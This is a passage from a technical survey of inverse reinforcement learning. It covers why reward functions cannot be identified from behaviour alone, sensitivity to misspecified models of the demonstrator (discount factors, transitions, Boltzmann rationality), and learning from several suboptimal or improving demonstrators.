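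The comparison exposes a gap in the argument for the conjecture. Every degenerate pair contains the policy. If the shortest program for the policy runs the true planner on the true reward, then every degenerate pair must also contain that planner and reward, plus its own extra instructions, so the true pair is the shortest. Showing that the true pair is complicated does not rule this out, because the policy may be just as complicated.

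*Preferences and biases, the information argument* supports the conjecture with a shorter argument, that preferences and biases together contain more information than behaviour does. From the true pair, a learner could calculate both what the person will do and how far each action falls short of what she wants. The program for the pair must therefore be at least as long as the shortest program that gives both. The shortest program for both is longer than the shortest program for the policy alone, unless the mistakes can be derived from the policy by a short calculation. Nobody has found such a calculation, which is evidence that none exists. But if the true pair is the shortest program for the policy, a learner that finds this program has also found the mistakes, so the information argument assumes the point in dispute. The NeurIPS reviewer called the corresponding assumption strong and unjustified,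 but found the reply to this criticism convincing.

In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence could favour Einstein's theory over this one, but a physicist can use either because their predictions are identical. By contrast, two sets of preferences that predict identical behaviour can have "vastly different consequences" once a machine sets out to maximise them. A comment on the essay describes someone who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. One explanation is that drinking coffee is a mistake, caused by not being able to wake up without it. Another is that avoiding heroin is the mistake, because she would act as though she wanted it once she had tried it.

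This contrast is not complete, because physicists also ask what would have happened under other conditions. A law that merely lists the actual events gives the useless answer that the same events would have happened anyway. But physicists have data that bear on such questions, because the same law operates under many conditions and an experimenter can create new ones. A person has only one policy for the learner to explain, and nobody can give her planner a different reward function to see what policy results. Experiments that pay people to reach a stated goal come close to this, provided the participants adopt the goal and pursue it as they pursue their own.

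The comparison with physics therefore weakens the support for the conjecture, but not what Armstrong and Mindermann proved. Whether the conjecture is true depends on what produces human behaviour. If people had something like a stored reward function that they pursued with a few regular errors, the shortest description of their behaviour might well include that function. Onlookers sometimes infer motives by looking for the simplest explanation. Suppose a man says he cares about the poor, but gives little, gives conspicuously and doesn't check whether the money helps. An onlooker can accept his stated motive and find a separate excuse for each of these facts, or choose the simpler explanation that he wants people to think he cares.

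If behaviour instead comes from many mechanisms that do not divide into wants and ways of pursuing them, the shortest program for it will not divide that way either, and any decomposition will need extra information. Even in the favourable case, the reversed pair would always keep some probability. If it were five bits longer than the true pair, the odds against it would be 32 to 1. A permanent doubt of this size would be harmless between physical theories with identical predictions, but here the learner would be unsure whether to do what someone wants or the exact opposite.

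Another approach is to look for a reward function that is much simpler than the behaviour it explains. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises such a measure by Kosoy. It is roughly the gap in complexity between a given reward function and the simplest policy that does at least as well as the observed one under that reward function. A large gap, with the policy more complex, is evidence of a real goal. The degenerate pairs all score badly. Rewarding the demonstrator for whatever she does takes as long to describe as her behaviour, so the gap is about zero. Under a reward of zero, even the simplest policy does as well as hers. The reversed reward also scores badly if she is good at getting what she wants, because some very simple policy will then be better than hers at getting the opposite.

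Kosoy's measure can exclude these pairs because it assumes that an agent with a goal is effective at achieving it. Evans and colleagues describe a smoker who wishes to quit. This person is effective at smoking, so the measure could easily treat smoking as the goal. The assumption may hold for most of what people do, but we cannot tell from their behaviour alone where it holds.

### Normative assumptions and where they might come from

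Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which say what counts as a preference or as a mistake and which observation cannot supply. They express the point in terms of probability. The likelihood of a policy under a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

summed over all planners p, so the learner cannot calculate it without a probability for each planner. The Boltzmann-rational model is one such assumption. It treats what a person does most often as what she values most, which is why it misreads the smoker.

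They regard their result as an instance of the philosopher David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows solely from premises about what is. Here behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". The parallel is imperfect, since what a person wants is arguably a fact about her. It is closest when the learner will act on its conclusion. For example, a machine that classifies her watching television on a tired evening as a mistake, and then keeps prompting her to exercise, is acting on a judgement about how she ought to live.

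A learner can exclude the three degenerate pairs by assuming only that people have preferences and are neither always rational nor always anti-rational. But countless other pairs are nearly degenerate, such as one that gives a sensible account of a person's working life but matches the greedy pair on her home life. It is not known how much a learner must assume to exclude those as well.

People are an obvious source of assumptions. They constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that did not come from observation and that go beyond a preference for simplicity.

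*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic view of how easily a machine could learn what people prefer. On the optimistic view, a few labelled examples would be enough, such as "this is a bias" or "people are at least weakly rational". Once the machine had a rough idea of what a preference is, it could learn the rest from psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels. Without that rough idea, it would treat all this text as more behaviour to predict. For instance, a politician's speech is evidence of what politicians say, but a listener needs to understand politicians to know how much of it to believe.

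On the pessimistic view, preferences and biases share too many mechanisms in the brain for a few examples to separate them. Armstrong points out that moral disapproval of impurity reuses part of the emotion of disgust. He also thinks the effect of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay is formally very close to a taste, and quite unlike other biases such as hindsight bias. A machine might then agree with people on all the labelled examples and go wrong on the next case. More intelligence would not help, just as it would not help a system that had learned to classify images from wrong labels. The machine also could not easily copy the human ability to interpret other people, because it would have the same problem separating that ability from the rest of the brain.

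Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's essay, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people discount the future more heavily in their actions than in their stated preferences. If the same underlying preference is behind both, the difference must come from bias. This comparison could reduce the number of labels a machine needs, but someone still has to say which of the two is closer to the underlying preference, and the comparison cannot reveal a bias that affects both equally.

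Asking people to choose between options does not avoid the problem either. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that such choices cannot separate how much people value the options from how much attention they give and what they choose by default. Suppose someone picks one option over another 80% of the time, or with log-odds of about 1.39. She may value it 1.39 more than the other and give the choice her full attention, or value it 13.9 more and give the choice a tenth of her attention. Neither more answers of the same kind nor a larger model would distinguish these cases.

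A learner might do better if it could see how the demonstrator reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and can lose only if Bob holds the other two tens. That is improbable, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice stays in the hand. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his behaviour that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to stay in. If Alice were a computer program, its code might show which one she has. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and stays in if it is below one half.

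Reading the code this way works only if a variable named "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. A second essay in Armstrong's series, also called *Learning human preferences*, distinguishes knowing an agent's algorithm from knowing which of its parts are beliefs, preferences and rules for choosing actions. The same algorithm can be labelled in many ways. The simplest labellings tend to reduce the beliefs and preferences to parts that only pass information along, and assign everything else to the part that selects actions. The result is almost exactly the indifferent planner again.

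The essay suggests adding assumptions about how each part behaves, for instance that preferences change more slowly than beliefs or that a red face and shouting indicate anger. Each assumption rules out some labellings. Comments on the essay disagree about how much the brain's structure would help. Preferences may be only a summary that onlookers calculate from the whole algorithm, rather than a part of it. But a separate account of goals can make a description shorter. When two hockey teams change ends, for example, it is much easier to say that each now attacks the other net than to describe every player's new movements.

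Even if the parts of a person's brain were correctly labelled, there might not be a single objective to find there. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin considers the reward functions in people's brains as a possible target for a machine meant to serve them. He notes that people value things in many different ways, and that someone would have to choose which of these the machine should learn.

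## Theory: how wrong the learner's picture of the demonstrator may be

A learner that knows nothing about the planner cannot rule out any reward function, but most learners have a behavioural model that is roughly right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked whether such a model is enough to recover the right reward function. They expect every model of human behaviour to contain some error, except perhaps in very narrow domains, and cite evidence that recorded human behaviour differs detectably from behaviour generated with the standard models.

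### A definition of robustness

Let p be the planner and f the learner's behavioural model. If the true reward function is R, the demonstrator follows the policy p(R), and a learner with unlimited data settles on some R′ for which f(R′) = p(R). Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with p if every such R′ is equivalent to R, whatever R is. To exclude awkward cases, they also require that the learner succeed when its model is correct and that the demonstrator never follow a policy that is impossible under the model.

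They use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires R and R′ to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter one requires R and R′ to rank all policies in the same order. The full ranking matters because a machine often cannot find the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones.

Two reward functions give the same full ranking exactly when one can be turned into the other by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and redistribution. Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. If an action is equally likely to lead to either of two places, a reward of 1 in each is equivalent to 2 in one and 0 in the other.

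Skalse and Abate then prove that f is robust to p only if the demonstrator always behaves as f would predict for someone with an equivalent reward function. This lets them work out exactly which errors each standard model can withstand.

### What the standard models can withstand

The optimality model is not robust to any misspecification. In the version Skalse and Abate analyse, the demonstrator sometimes takes each optimal action and never takes a suboptimal one, so a learner using this model treats every action it sees as optimal. If a walker in a two-armed maze takes the wrong arm one time in five, the learner will conclude that both arms are equally good. Even a demonstrator who always acts optimally does not reveal the full ranking of policies, because reward functions that agree on the best policy can rank the others differently.

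The Boltzmann-rational model does much better by the weaker standard. It recovers the best policies if and only if, in every situation, the demonstrator gives every action a nonzero probability and the best actions the highest probability. Someone who errs 20% of the time regardless of the stakes meets this condition, but the smoker who wishes to quit does not. Skalse and Abate think one could usually drop the nonzero-probability requirement, since most sensible algorithms would treat unobserved actions as very improbable.

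Recovering the full ranking of policies is harder. Suppose a walker faces two junctions, with food worth 1 at the first and 3 at the second, and errs 20% of the time at each. A Boltzmann learner infers that the two foods are worth the same. It therefore assigns equal value to a policy that is right only at the first junction and one that is right only at the second, although the second policy earns three times as much.

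A wrong β is the only error that leaves the full ranking of policies intact. A learner that assumes twice the true β halves every reward it infers, which does not change their order. The true β may even depend on the demonstrator's reward function, as long as it is the same in every situation.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a reason to expect similar results for other models. Suppose a model is continuous, so that slightly different rewards lead to slightly different behaviour, but its predictions do not depend on the overall scale of the rewards. Shrinking any reward function towards zero would then leave the predicted policy unchanged, so by continuity the model would predict that same policy for a reward of zero. It would therefore predict the same behaviour for every reward function. The predictions of a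 useful continuous model must therefore depend on scale, and it is natural for such a model to be robust to errors about scale.

In the third standard model, studied by Cao and colleagues, the demonstrator receives a bonus for unpredictability. A learner that uses this model recovers the full ranking only if its one mistake is about the size of the bonus. This demonstrator may often choose a worse action because it leads to places with more options, so a learner that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational can be wrong even about her best policies.

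### A wrong discount factor

None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor, by either standard. Skalse and Abate prove this for every behavioural model whose predictions are unaffected by potential shaping, in any environment where actions influence what happens next.

For example, suppose a walker can reach food worth 5 in one move or food worth 8 in two. Her discount factor is 0.5 and her β is 1. The far food is worth only 4 to her at the start, so she chooses the near food about 73% of the time. The learner wrongly believes that her discount factor is 0.9, and it knows everything else except the worth of the far food. From her choices, it infers that the far food is worth 4/0.9, or about 4.44, and concludes that she likes it less than the near food. A machine that relied on this conclusion would bring her the wrong food when both were within reach.

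The learner could keep using 0.9 to plan in the original maze, where it would head for the near food as she usually does. That is right if her impatience is part of what she wants. If her impatience is a mistake, and 0.9 is how she ought to weigh the future, the far food is worth 7.2 at the start and the learner has copied her error.

With a discount factor of 0.51, the learner would have estimated that the far food was worth 7.84, which is nearly right. But it had only one unknown to estimate. Suppose it also does not know the reward for the first move towards the far food, and the near food is still worth 5.

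| Reward function | First move towards far food | Reaching far food | Worth of far route at 0.50 | Worth of far route at 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4.08 |
| Inferred, if the first reward is known | 0 | 7.84 | 3.92 | 4 |
| Another that fits | 514 | −1,000 | 14 | 4 |

The last reward function explains the walker's choices perfectly if her discount factor is 0.51. At her real discount factor, it makes the far route worth 14, which reverses her preference. With larger offsetting rewards, an even smaller error in the discount factor would reverse it too. Skalse and Abate's proof works the same way, using shaping rewards that cancel at one discount factor but not at any other.

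Estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely, so a learner is likely to get a demonstrator's discount factor wrong. The learner could try to infer it along with the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies experts who share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. Simple extensions of an existing method allow degenerate solutions, in which several experts are assigned the same discount factor.

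### A wrong belief about how the world responds

The models are equally sensitive to wrong assumptions about transitions. Skalse and Abate give the example of a walker on a grid with a slippery floor, where a step to the right leads straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. Suppose she receives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal, with opposite signs for moves to the left. If she believes the floor is slippery, she goes right, expecting an average reward of 1. A learner that thinks she knows the floor is firm concludes that she likes moving right, but on a firm floor her true reward function favours moving left.

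The proof requires only one action, in one situation on the grid, whose outcome the demonstrator and the learner predict differently.

### How large the errors can be

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measured the size of the error and found that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking. Skalse and Abate had presumed that it would at the time of the 2022 analysis, which classed reward functions only as equivalent or not.

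Their measure, the STARC distance, ignores differences between reward functions that do not affect how they rank policies. For each reward function, it takes the smallest of the versions that differ only by shaping and redistribution, and rescales it to length one. The distance between two reward functions is half the ordinary distance between these rescaled versions. It is 0 if the functions rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and close to 0.5 for most pairs. When a machine optimises one function in place of the other, the worst-case loss, relative to the range of possible rewards, is small if and only if the distance is small.

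If the learner's discount factor or transitions are even slightly wrong, there is no guaranteed bound below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred and true reward functions. In the worst case, the inferred function is no closer to the truth than a random reward function typically is.

Small errors in predicted behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. A walker with a β of 1 who values the left arm 0.004 more than the right turns left 50.1% of the time. With the opposite preference, she would turn left 49.9% of the time, so an error of 0.2 percentage points in the model is enough to cause the reversal. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model can guarantee a distance below 1 when the demonstrator may depart slightly from its predictions.

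This walker would lose little if such a weak preference were reversed, and they do not find the example very worrying by itself. But excluding reward functions below some minimum size does not solve the problem, because a large reward function can consist almost entirely of shaping, with only a tiny preference underneath.

### When better models give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. Their learner chooses the reward parameters θ under which its model of the demonstrator gives the recorded actions the highest probability. They measure the model's error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p/q) over the demonstrator's actions, where p is her probability of taking an action and q is the probability the model gives it. A divergence of zero means the two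 probabilities always agree.

They begin with a worst case. For any behavioural model and any record of continuous actions, they construct a demonstrator whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, in every situation and for every reward function. The recorded actions are the ones she is most likely to take, yet the learner's squared error in θ is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate values of θ.

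For example, suppose someone chooses a number between 0 and 1, and a low θ favours low numbers. The learner sees a single choice, 0.1, and infers a low θ. The demonstrator actually has a high θ and behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except for a spike of probability at 0.1. If the spike is narrow enough, it barely affects the divergence. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because they require the demonstrator's quirks to fall exactly at the recorded actions.

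They exclude these cases by assuming strong log-concavity. Plotted against θ, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least some positive constant c. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as θ increases, it cannot become more attractive again. If both the demonstrator and the model meet this condition, then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × divergence.

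This divergence covers only the true reward function and weights situations by how often the demonstrator encounters them, so the model does not have to be accurate everywhere. The bound applies to the squared error, so halving the guaranteed error in θ requires reducing the divergence to a quarter of its value.

The size of c also matters. Suppose θ is the worth of the food at a single turn in the maze, and β is 1. If the walker turns the right way with probability q, the curvature is q(1 − q), which is 0.16 when q is 0.8 but only about 0.01 when q is 0.99. If one of the candidate values of θ would make her right 99% of the time, 2/c is about 200.

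Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that particular biases cause. For a demonstrator whose discount factor γ* differs from the learner's assumed γ, it is at most

2 |A| R_max |γ − γ*| / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ*)],

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. A similar bound holds for false beliefs about transitions. Both bounds shrink to zero with the bias, but they can be loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound on the divergence is about 9. A model that gave all five actions equal probability would have a divergence of at most 1.6.

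### Tests with simulated and human demonstrators

Bounds this loose do not show how large the errors are in practice. Hong and colleagues first tested this on three grids, where the learner had to infer how much a goal was worth. The grids contained lava that trapped the agent and a waypoint with a reward of 1, and moves went astray 30% of the time. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated how often this happened, while others were too short-sighted. In both cases, the reward error rose less than proportionally with the divergence.

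They then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position as a fraction of the environment's width. The simulated demonstrators either misjudged the power of the engines or were still learning to play, and the results were similar.

In the human test, the demonstrator was a single policy trained to imitate games played by ten people. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, particularly in the two versions of the game where the pad was off-centre. The learner's model of the demonstrator mixed the imitation policy with a near-optimal policy in varying proportions. As the imitation policy's share increased, the error in the inferred position fell, and no small model error led to a very large reward error.

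These results support the claim that better models lead to better inferences, but only for one way of improving a model. Every model in the human test interpolated between near-optimal play and the imitation policy. Another model could diverge from human play by the same amount but be wrong in a different way. Combining ten players into one policy also hides differences between them. In every experiment the learner had only one unknown number to infer, as in the first version of the discount example, where a small error did little harm.

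### The dispute over the assumptions

Skalse and Abate object to measuring error by the squared distance between reward functions. Doubling every reward can produce a large distance without changing how policies are ranked, while a reward function with very small values is close to its negation, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that better measures exist. They chose a distance between parameters because inferred rewards are meant to be used in new environments, and in some of these even a small disagreement would cause a large loss. The objection is weak against the Lunar Lander results, because a pad's position has a natural scale, but much stronger against a general theorem about reward functions.

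The dispute over log-concavity is more fundamental. Skalse and Abate call the condition opaque and complain that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether it typically holds. They also object to the assumption that a single reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real problems. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation task that violates log-concavity, and they warn that relying on their bound when the condition fails could lead to "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it".

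Strong log-concavity also rules out the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate's results depend on. If two reward functions differ only by shaping, they predict the same behaviour, and so does every weighted average of the two. The logarithm of each action's probability is then constant between them, which strong log-concavity forbids. The reward function with 514 and −1,000 in the table therefore could not be a candidate alongside simpler ones that predict the same behaviour.

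The two sets of theorems are therefore compatible. Skalse and Abate show that a learner with a slightly wrong model of the demonstrator has no guarantee of inferring a reward function close to the true one if it has to consider every possible reward function. Hong and colleagues show that the error in the inferred reward stays in proportion to the error in the model if every difference between the candidate reward functions has a clear effect on behaviour.

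Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidate reward functions might preserve some guarantees. In their framework, a single pair of reward functions is enough to show that a model is not robust, even if the learner would do well in most cases. For example, a learner that knows that only one transition carries any reward can be robust to a wrong discount factor, but only because the discount factor then doesn't affect which policies are best. A learner will probably succeed if it searches within a set of reward functions on which the model is robust and the true reward function probably belongs to that set. Neither side has shown that human preferences belong to such a set.

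*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee under restrictions of this kind. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner knows how each environment responds to actions. The learner chooses where to watch the expert, first trying each environment in turn and then favouring those that would reveal most about what remains uncertain. After n rounds, the loss from using the inferred reward in any of these environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. If the expert does not behave exactly as the model assumes, for instance because the learner has the wrong β, the guarantee still holds, with an additional error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

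A learner can also try to reduce misspecification by watching people in tasks where the reward is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* describes earlier work that used such tasks to estimate people's β or their beliefs about how the world responds. One study used the knowledge that hitting obstacles is undesirable to estimate drivers' skill. The paper's own method instead learns directly which rewards go with which behaviour. Both approaches depend on people making the same kinds of mistakes when the reward is unknown, and on the rewards in the first set of tasks having been identified correctly.

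## Theory: several imperfect demonstrators, and one who is still learning

A learner can use imperfect behaviour without a model of how the demonstrator errs, if it knows how much reward she loses through her errors. It can then rule out every reward function under which she would have lost more. The remaining reward functions make up her feasible reward set. For one demonstrator this set is usually large, but several demonstrators who fall short in different ways can narrow it. The learner can also infer more from watching a single demonstrator improve than from her final policy alone.

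### Feasible reward sets

Let d be the share of her time that a demonstrator gives to each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Under a reward function r she earns r·d, the average of the rewards weighted by those shares. Her suboptimality gap is

gap(r, d) = max r·d′ − r·d,

where the maximum runs over the shares d′ that any policy could produce. Her feasible reward set for a limit ε contains every r for which the gap is at most ε. The learner must also fix the scale of the rewards, since dividing them all by a large enough number would bring any gap under any limit.

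Suppose that a maze has three arms, with food worth 0.5 on the left, 0.3 in the middle and 0.2 on the right. At first the learner knows only that the three worths add up to 1 and that none is negative. Two of the numbers determine the third, so the candidate reward functions fill a triangle. Ann always goes to the middle arm, and someone tells the learner that she earns at most 0.2 less than the best walker could. This limit rules out the parts of the triangle where another arm is worth over 0.2 more than the middle one. Ben always goes right and has a limit of 0.3. Cara always goes left and has a limit of 0. Each walker's choice and limit leave a set of candidates, and a reward function is compatible with several walkers if it lies in all of their sets.

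| Walkers observed | Possible worth of left arm | Middle arm | Right arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 to 0.60 | 0.20 to 1 | 0 to 0.60 |
| Ben | 0 to 0.65 | 0 to 0.65 | 0.13 to 1 |
| Ann and Ben | 0 to 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.65 | 0.13 to 0.60 |
| Cara | 0.33 to 1 | 0 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.50 |
| All three | 0.33 to 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.43 | 0.13 to 0.40 |

Ann's and Ben's behaviour together shows that the left arm is worth at most 0.5, a tighter upper limit than either gives alone. If it were worth more than 0.5, the middle arm would have to be worth over 0.3 and the right arm over 0.2, and the total would exceed 1. But the left arm could still be worth nothing. Cara's behaviour rules that out, although on its own it would allow the other two arms to be worthless.

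### Adding weaker demonstrators to an optimal one

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) analyses this last arrangement, in which the learner knows that one demonstrator is optimal and knows a limit on how far each of the others falls short. The paper's example is a racing team that can observe professionals, test drivers and talented young drivers. In the simplest case, the optimal expert takes one action and a weaker expert takes another, after which both do the same. The learner can infer from the optimal expert's choice that her action is worth at least as much as the other, and from the weaker expert's limit that the difference is no larger than that limit.

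They prove that, in general, every compatible reward function consists of potential shaping plus a penalty for each action the optimal expert avoids. The weaker experts limit the penalties but not the shaping, so the ambiguity from shaping remains. An expert who behaves exactly like the optimal one adds no information. Neither does one whose loss is limited only to 1/(1 − γ) or more, because nobody could lose more than 1/(1 − γ) with rewards between 0 and 1.

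With a discount factor of 0.9, an action the optimal expert avoids could be up to 10 worse than the best one. If a weaker expert with a limit of 0.5 always takes that action, it can be at most 0.5 worse. If she takes it only one time in ten, it may be as much as 5 worse. The most useful extra experts therefore behave very differently from the optimal one but lose little by doing so. However, Poiani and colleagues show that the learner must collect recordings from every weaker expert, and can need many more recordings when these experts spread their choices thinly over many actions.

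### Doing without an optimal demonstrator

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) leave out Cara in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. Their learner has only imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit, and they assume that these limits do not exclude any of the reward functions the learner is meant to recover.

A new demonstrator narrows the joint set if and only if her limit is smaller than the largest gap she would have under any reward function still in the set. After Ann and Ben, always going left could lose as much as 0.65, when the arms are worth 0, 0.65 and 0.35. So a newcomer who always goes left narrows the set if her limit is below 0.65 and leaves it unchanged otherwise.

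Kim and colleagues also give a condition that is easier to check. Suppose the earlier demonstrators used n different combinations of situation and action, and the newcomer spends a share α of her time on combinations that none of them used. She narrows the set if her limit is below α/n. The proof uses a reward function that gives 1/n for each combination already seen and 0 for the rest. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under this function, but the newcomer would lose α/n, so her limit excludes it. If the earlier demonstrators used 50 combinations and she spends a tenth of her time on others, her limit has to be below 0.002. The threshold is low partly because the rewards for all the combinations must add up to 1.

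A smaller set is useful only if what remains is close to the truth. Kim and colleagues measure this by the largest gap that truly optimal behaviour d* would have under any reward function left in the joint set. They bound it in two ways. The simpler bound depends on how closely some demonstrator, or some weighted average of demonstrators, approaches optimal behaviour:

largest gap ≤ (sum of the absolute differences between d and d*) + ε.

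Suppose someone picks the better of two options 99% of the time and has a limit of 0.01. The differences add up to 0.02, so the largest gap is at most 0.03.

The other bound requires, instead of closeness, that for every seriously wrong reward function there is some demonstrator whose behaviour rules it out. Her limit must be nearly tight under a reward function that makes d* optimal, and her disadvantage relative to d* must be greater under the wrong function. She would then exceed her limit under the wrong function, so it is excluded. If this condition holds with a tolerance of δ, the largest gap is at most δ. A finite number of demonstrators is enough to meet the condition.

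Kim and colleagues say this second result needs coverage rather than a near-optimal demonstrator. But coverage cannot make up for loose limits. If the arms of a maze differ in worth by at most 0.2, no choice among them can lose more than 0.2, so every walker with a limit of 0.2 or more is compatible with all such reward functions. Under some of these functions, the arm that is actually best is worth 0.2 less than the others. In a single choice like this one, δ therefore cannot be smaller than the smallest declared limit.

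### How likelihood and ranking methods can fail

Maximum-entropy methods instead fit one reward function to all the recordings, using a Boltzmann-type model with a β for each demonstrator. Suppose two people who always pick the worse option join the person who picks the better one 99% of the time, and β is 1 for everybody. The better option then accounts for only 33% of the choices, so the method infers that the worse option is worth log(0.67/0.33) ≈ 0.71 more. In the feasible-set approach, the two newcomers would have a limit of 1, which excludes nothing, but the reliable person's limit would still cap the worse option's advantage at about 0.01.

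Giving unreliable people a lower β does not prevent this, because enough of them can still outweigh the reliable one. Kim and colleagues prove that the error can stay large even when their own bound is arbitrarily close to zero. Their proof covers methods that set each β in advance, possibly from the declared limits.

They construct a similar case for methods that learn from rankings. These methods usually assume that a judge ranks demonstration j above demonstration i with probability

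exp(r(j)) / [exp(r(i)) + exp(r(j))],

where r(j) is the total reward of demonstration j. Suppose there are three options and only the first has any value. One person always picks it, two people pick the second option 95% of the time and the first 5%, and a fourth always picks the third. The judge ranks each of the first three people above the fourth but doesn't compare them with one another. The second option features in two of the three comparisons, so the method gives it all the reward. Had the judge also ranked the best person above the two who mostly pick the second option, the method would have given all the reward to the first. The failure therefore comes from missing comparisons, whereas the maximum-entropy method failed because it counted heads.

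### Tests on a grid and with a language model

Kim and colleagues tested their approach on a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that can move the agent to another square. An optimal agent knows what to do at every portal. In one series of tests, the first demonstrator knew about one portal, the second about two, and so on up to 20. In another, each demonstrator knew about a different single portal and ignored the rest. The scores below, averaged over 20 random maps, are the gap of truly optimal behaviour under the inferred reward function, so lower is better.

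| Demonstrators | Method | Score with 1 demonstrator | Score with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly knowledgeable | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly knowledgeable | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second series is more striking because no demonstrator was close to optimal. Maximum entropy hardly improved there because it fitted the pooled behaviour, in which nearly everyone ignored any given portal. The tests used the same limit of 0.1 and the same β of 1 for every demonstrator, so neither method had information about which demonstrators were better.

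These scores also depend on how the learner picks one reward function from the joint set. A constant reward function would score a perfect zero but would be useless for planning. Kim and colleagues avoid it by choosing the function under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline policy that is assumed to be much worse, such as acting at random. This rule works only if somebody demonstrates the right actions. In the three-armed maze, with a random baseline, the learner would conclude that the left arm is worthless because neither Ann nor Ben goes there. On the grid, though, the 20 specialists together showed the right action at every portal.

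The other test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic problems. Each problem took one to five tool calls, using a set of five tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The test measured how often the trained model scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. The feasible-set method succeeded 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing, because the demonstrations it learned to favour were full of wrong calls.

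### What someone has to tell the learner

All of this requires a true upper limit on each demonstrator's gap, which is how far she falls short of what she wants. A learner that knows nothing about her planner cannot work out this limit by watching her. A limit that is too high excludes little, while one that is too low can exclude her true objective. For example, a learner that wrongly believed Ann's limit to be 0 would conclude that the middle arm is at least as good as the left one.

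The learner also gets no warning of such a mistake, because a constant reward function satisfies every limit and the joint set therefore never becomes empty, however false the limits are. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that limits may be unavailable in practice. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring how well the result performs on held-out data, but this requires another way to tell good performance from bad.

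Rankings are one alternative, because a judge may know which of two attempts is better without knowing how far either is from the best. T-REX, the method in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), learns a reward function from ranked demonstrations. If the reward function captures what makes the better attempts better, a machine that optimises it can do better than any of the demonstrators. On Atari video games, machines trained this way significantly outperformed the demonstrators, even with a modest number of wrong rankings. A later version, D-REX, generates the rankings without a judge. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of noise, and ranks the resulting behaviour on the assumption that more noise makes it worse.

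Comparisons can also narrow a feasible set. Suppose someone tells the learner that Ann does better than Ben by at least 0.1. This excludes the constant reward function, under which they would do equally well. Comparisons can also reveal errors. If Ben's limit were 0.05, no reward function could satisfy both statements, and the learner would know that one of them was false. Margins add up, so if Ann beats Ben by 0.1 and Ben beats a fourth walker by 0.2, the best and worst policies must differ by at least 0.3.

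A failed demonstration can play the same role if a judge says how much better a successful one was. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work that reduced ambiguity by combining successes with failures, and their baseline policy is itself behaviour that someone has labelled as bad. Such labels are easiest to give when one demonstrator is plainly better than another. When each is good at a different part of the task, as the specialists on the grid were, there may be no meaningful way to rank them.

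### Watching someone improve

Rankings can also come from the order in which attempts were made. *T-REX* worked with labels that treated a program's later attempts as better as it gradually improved at a task. A demonstrator who is still learning therefore supplies some of the missing information herself, provided that something is known about how she learns.

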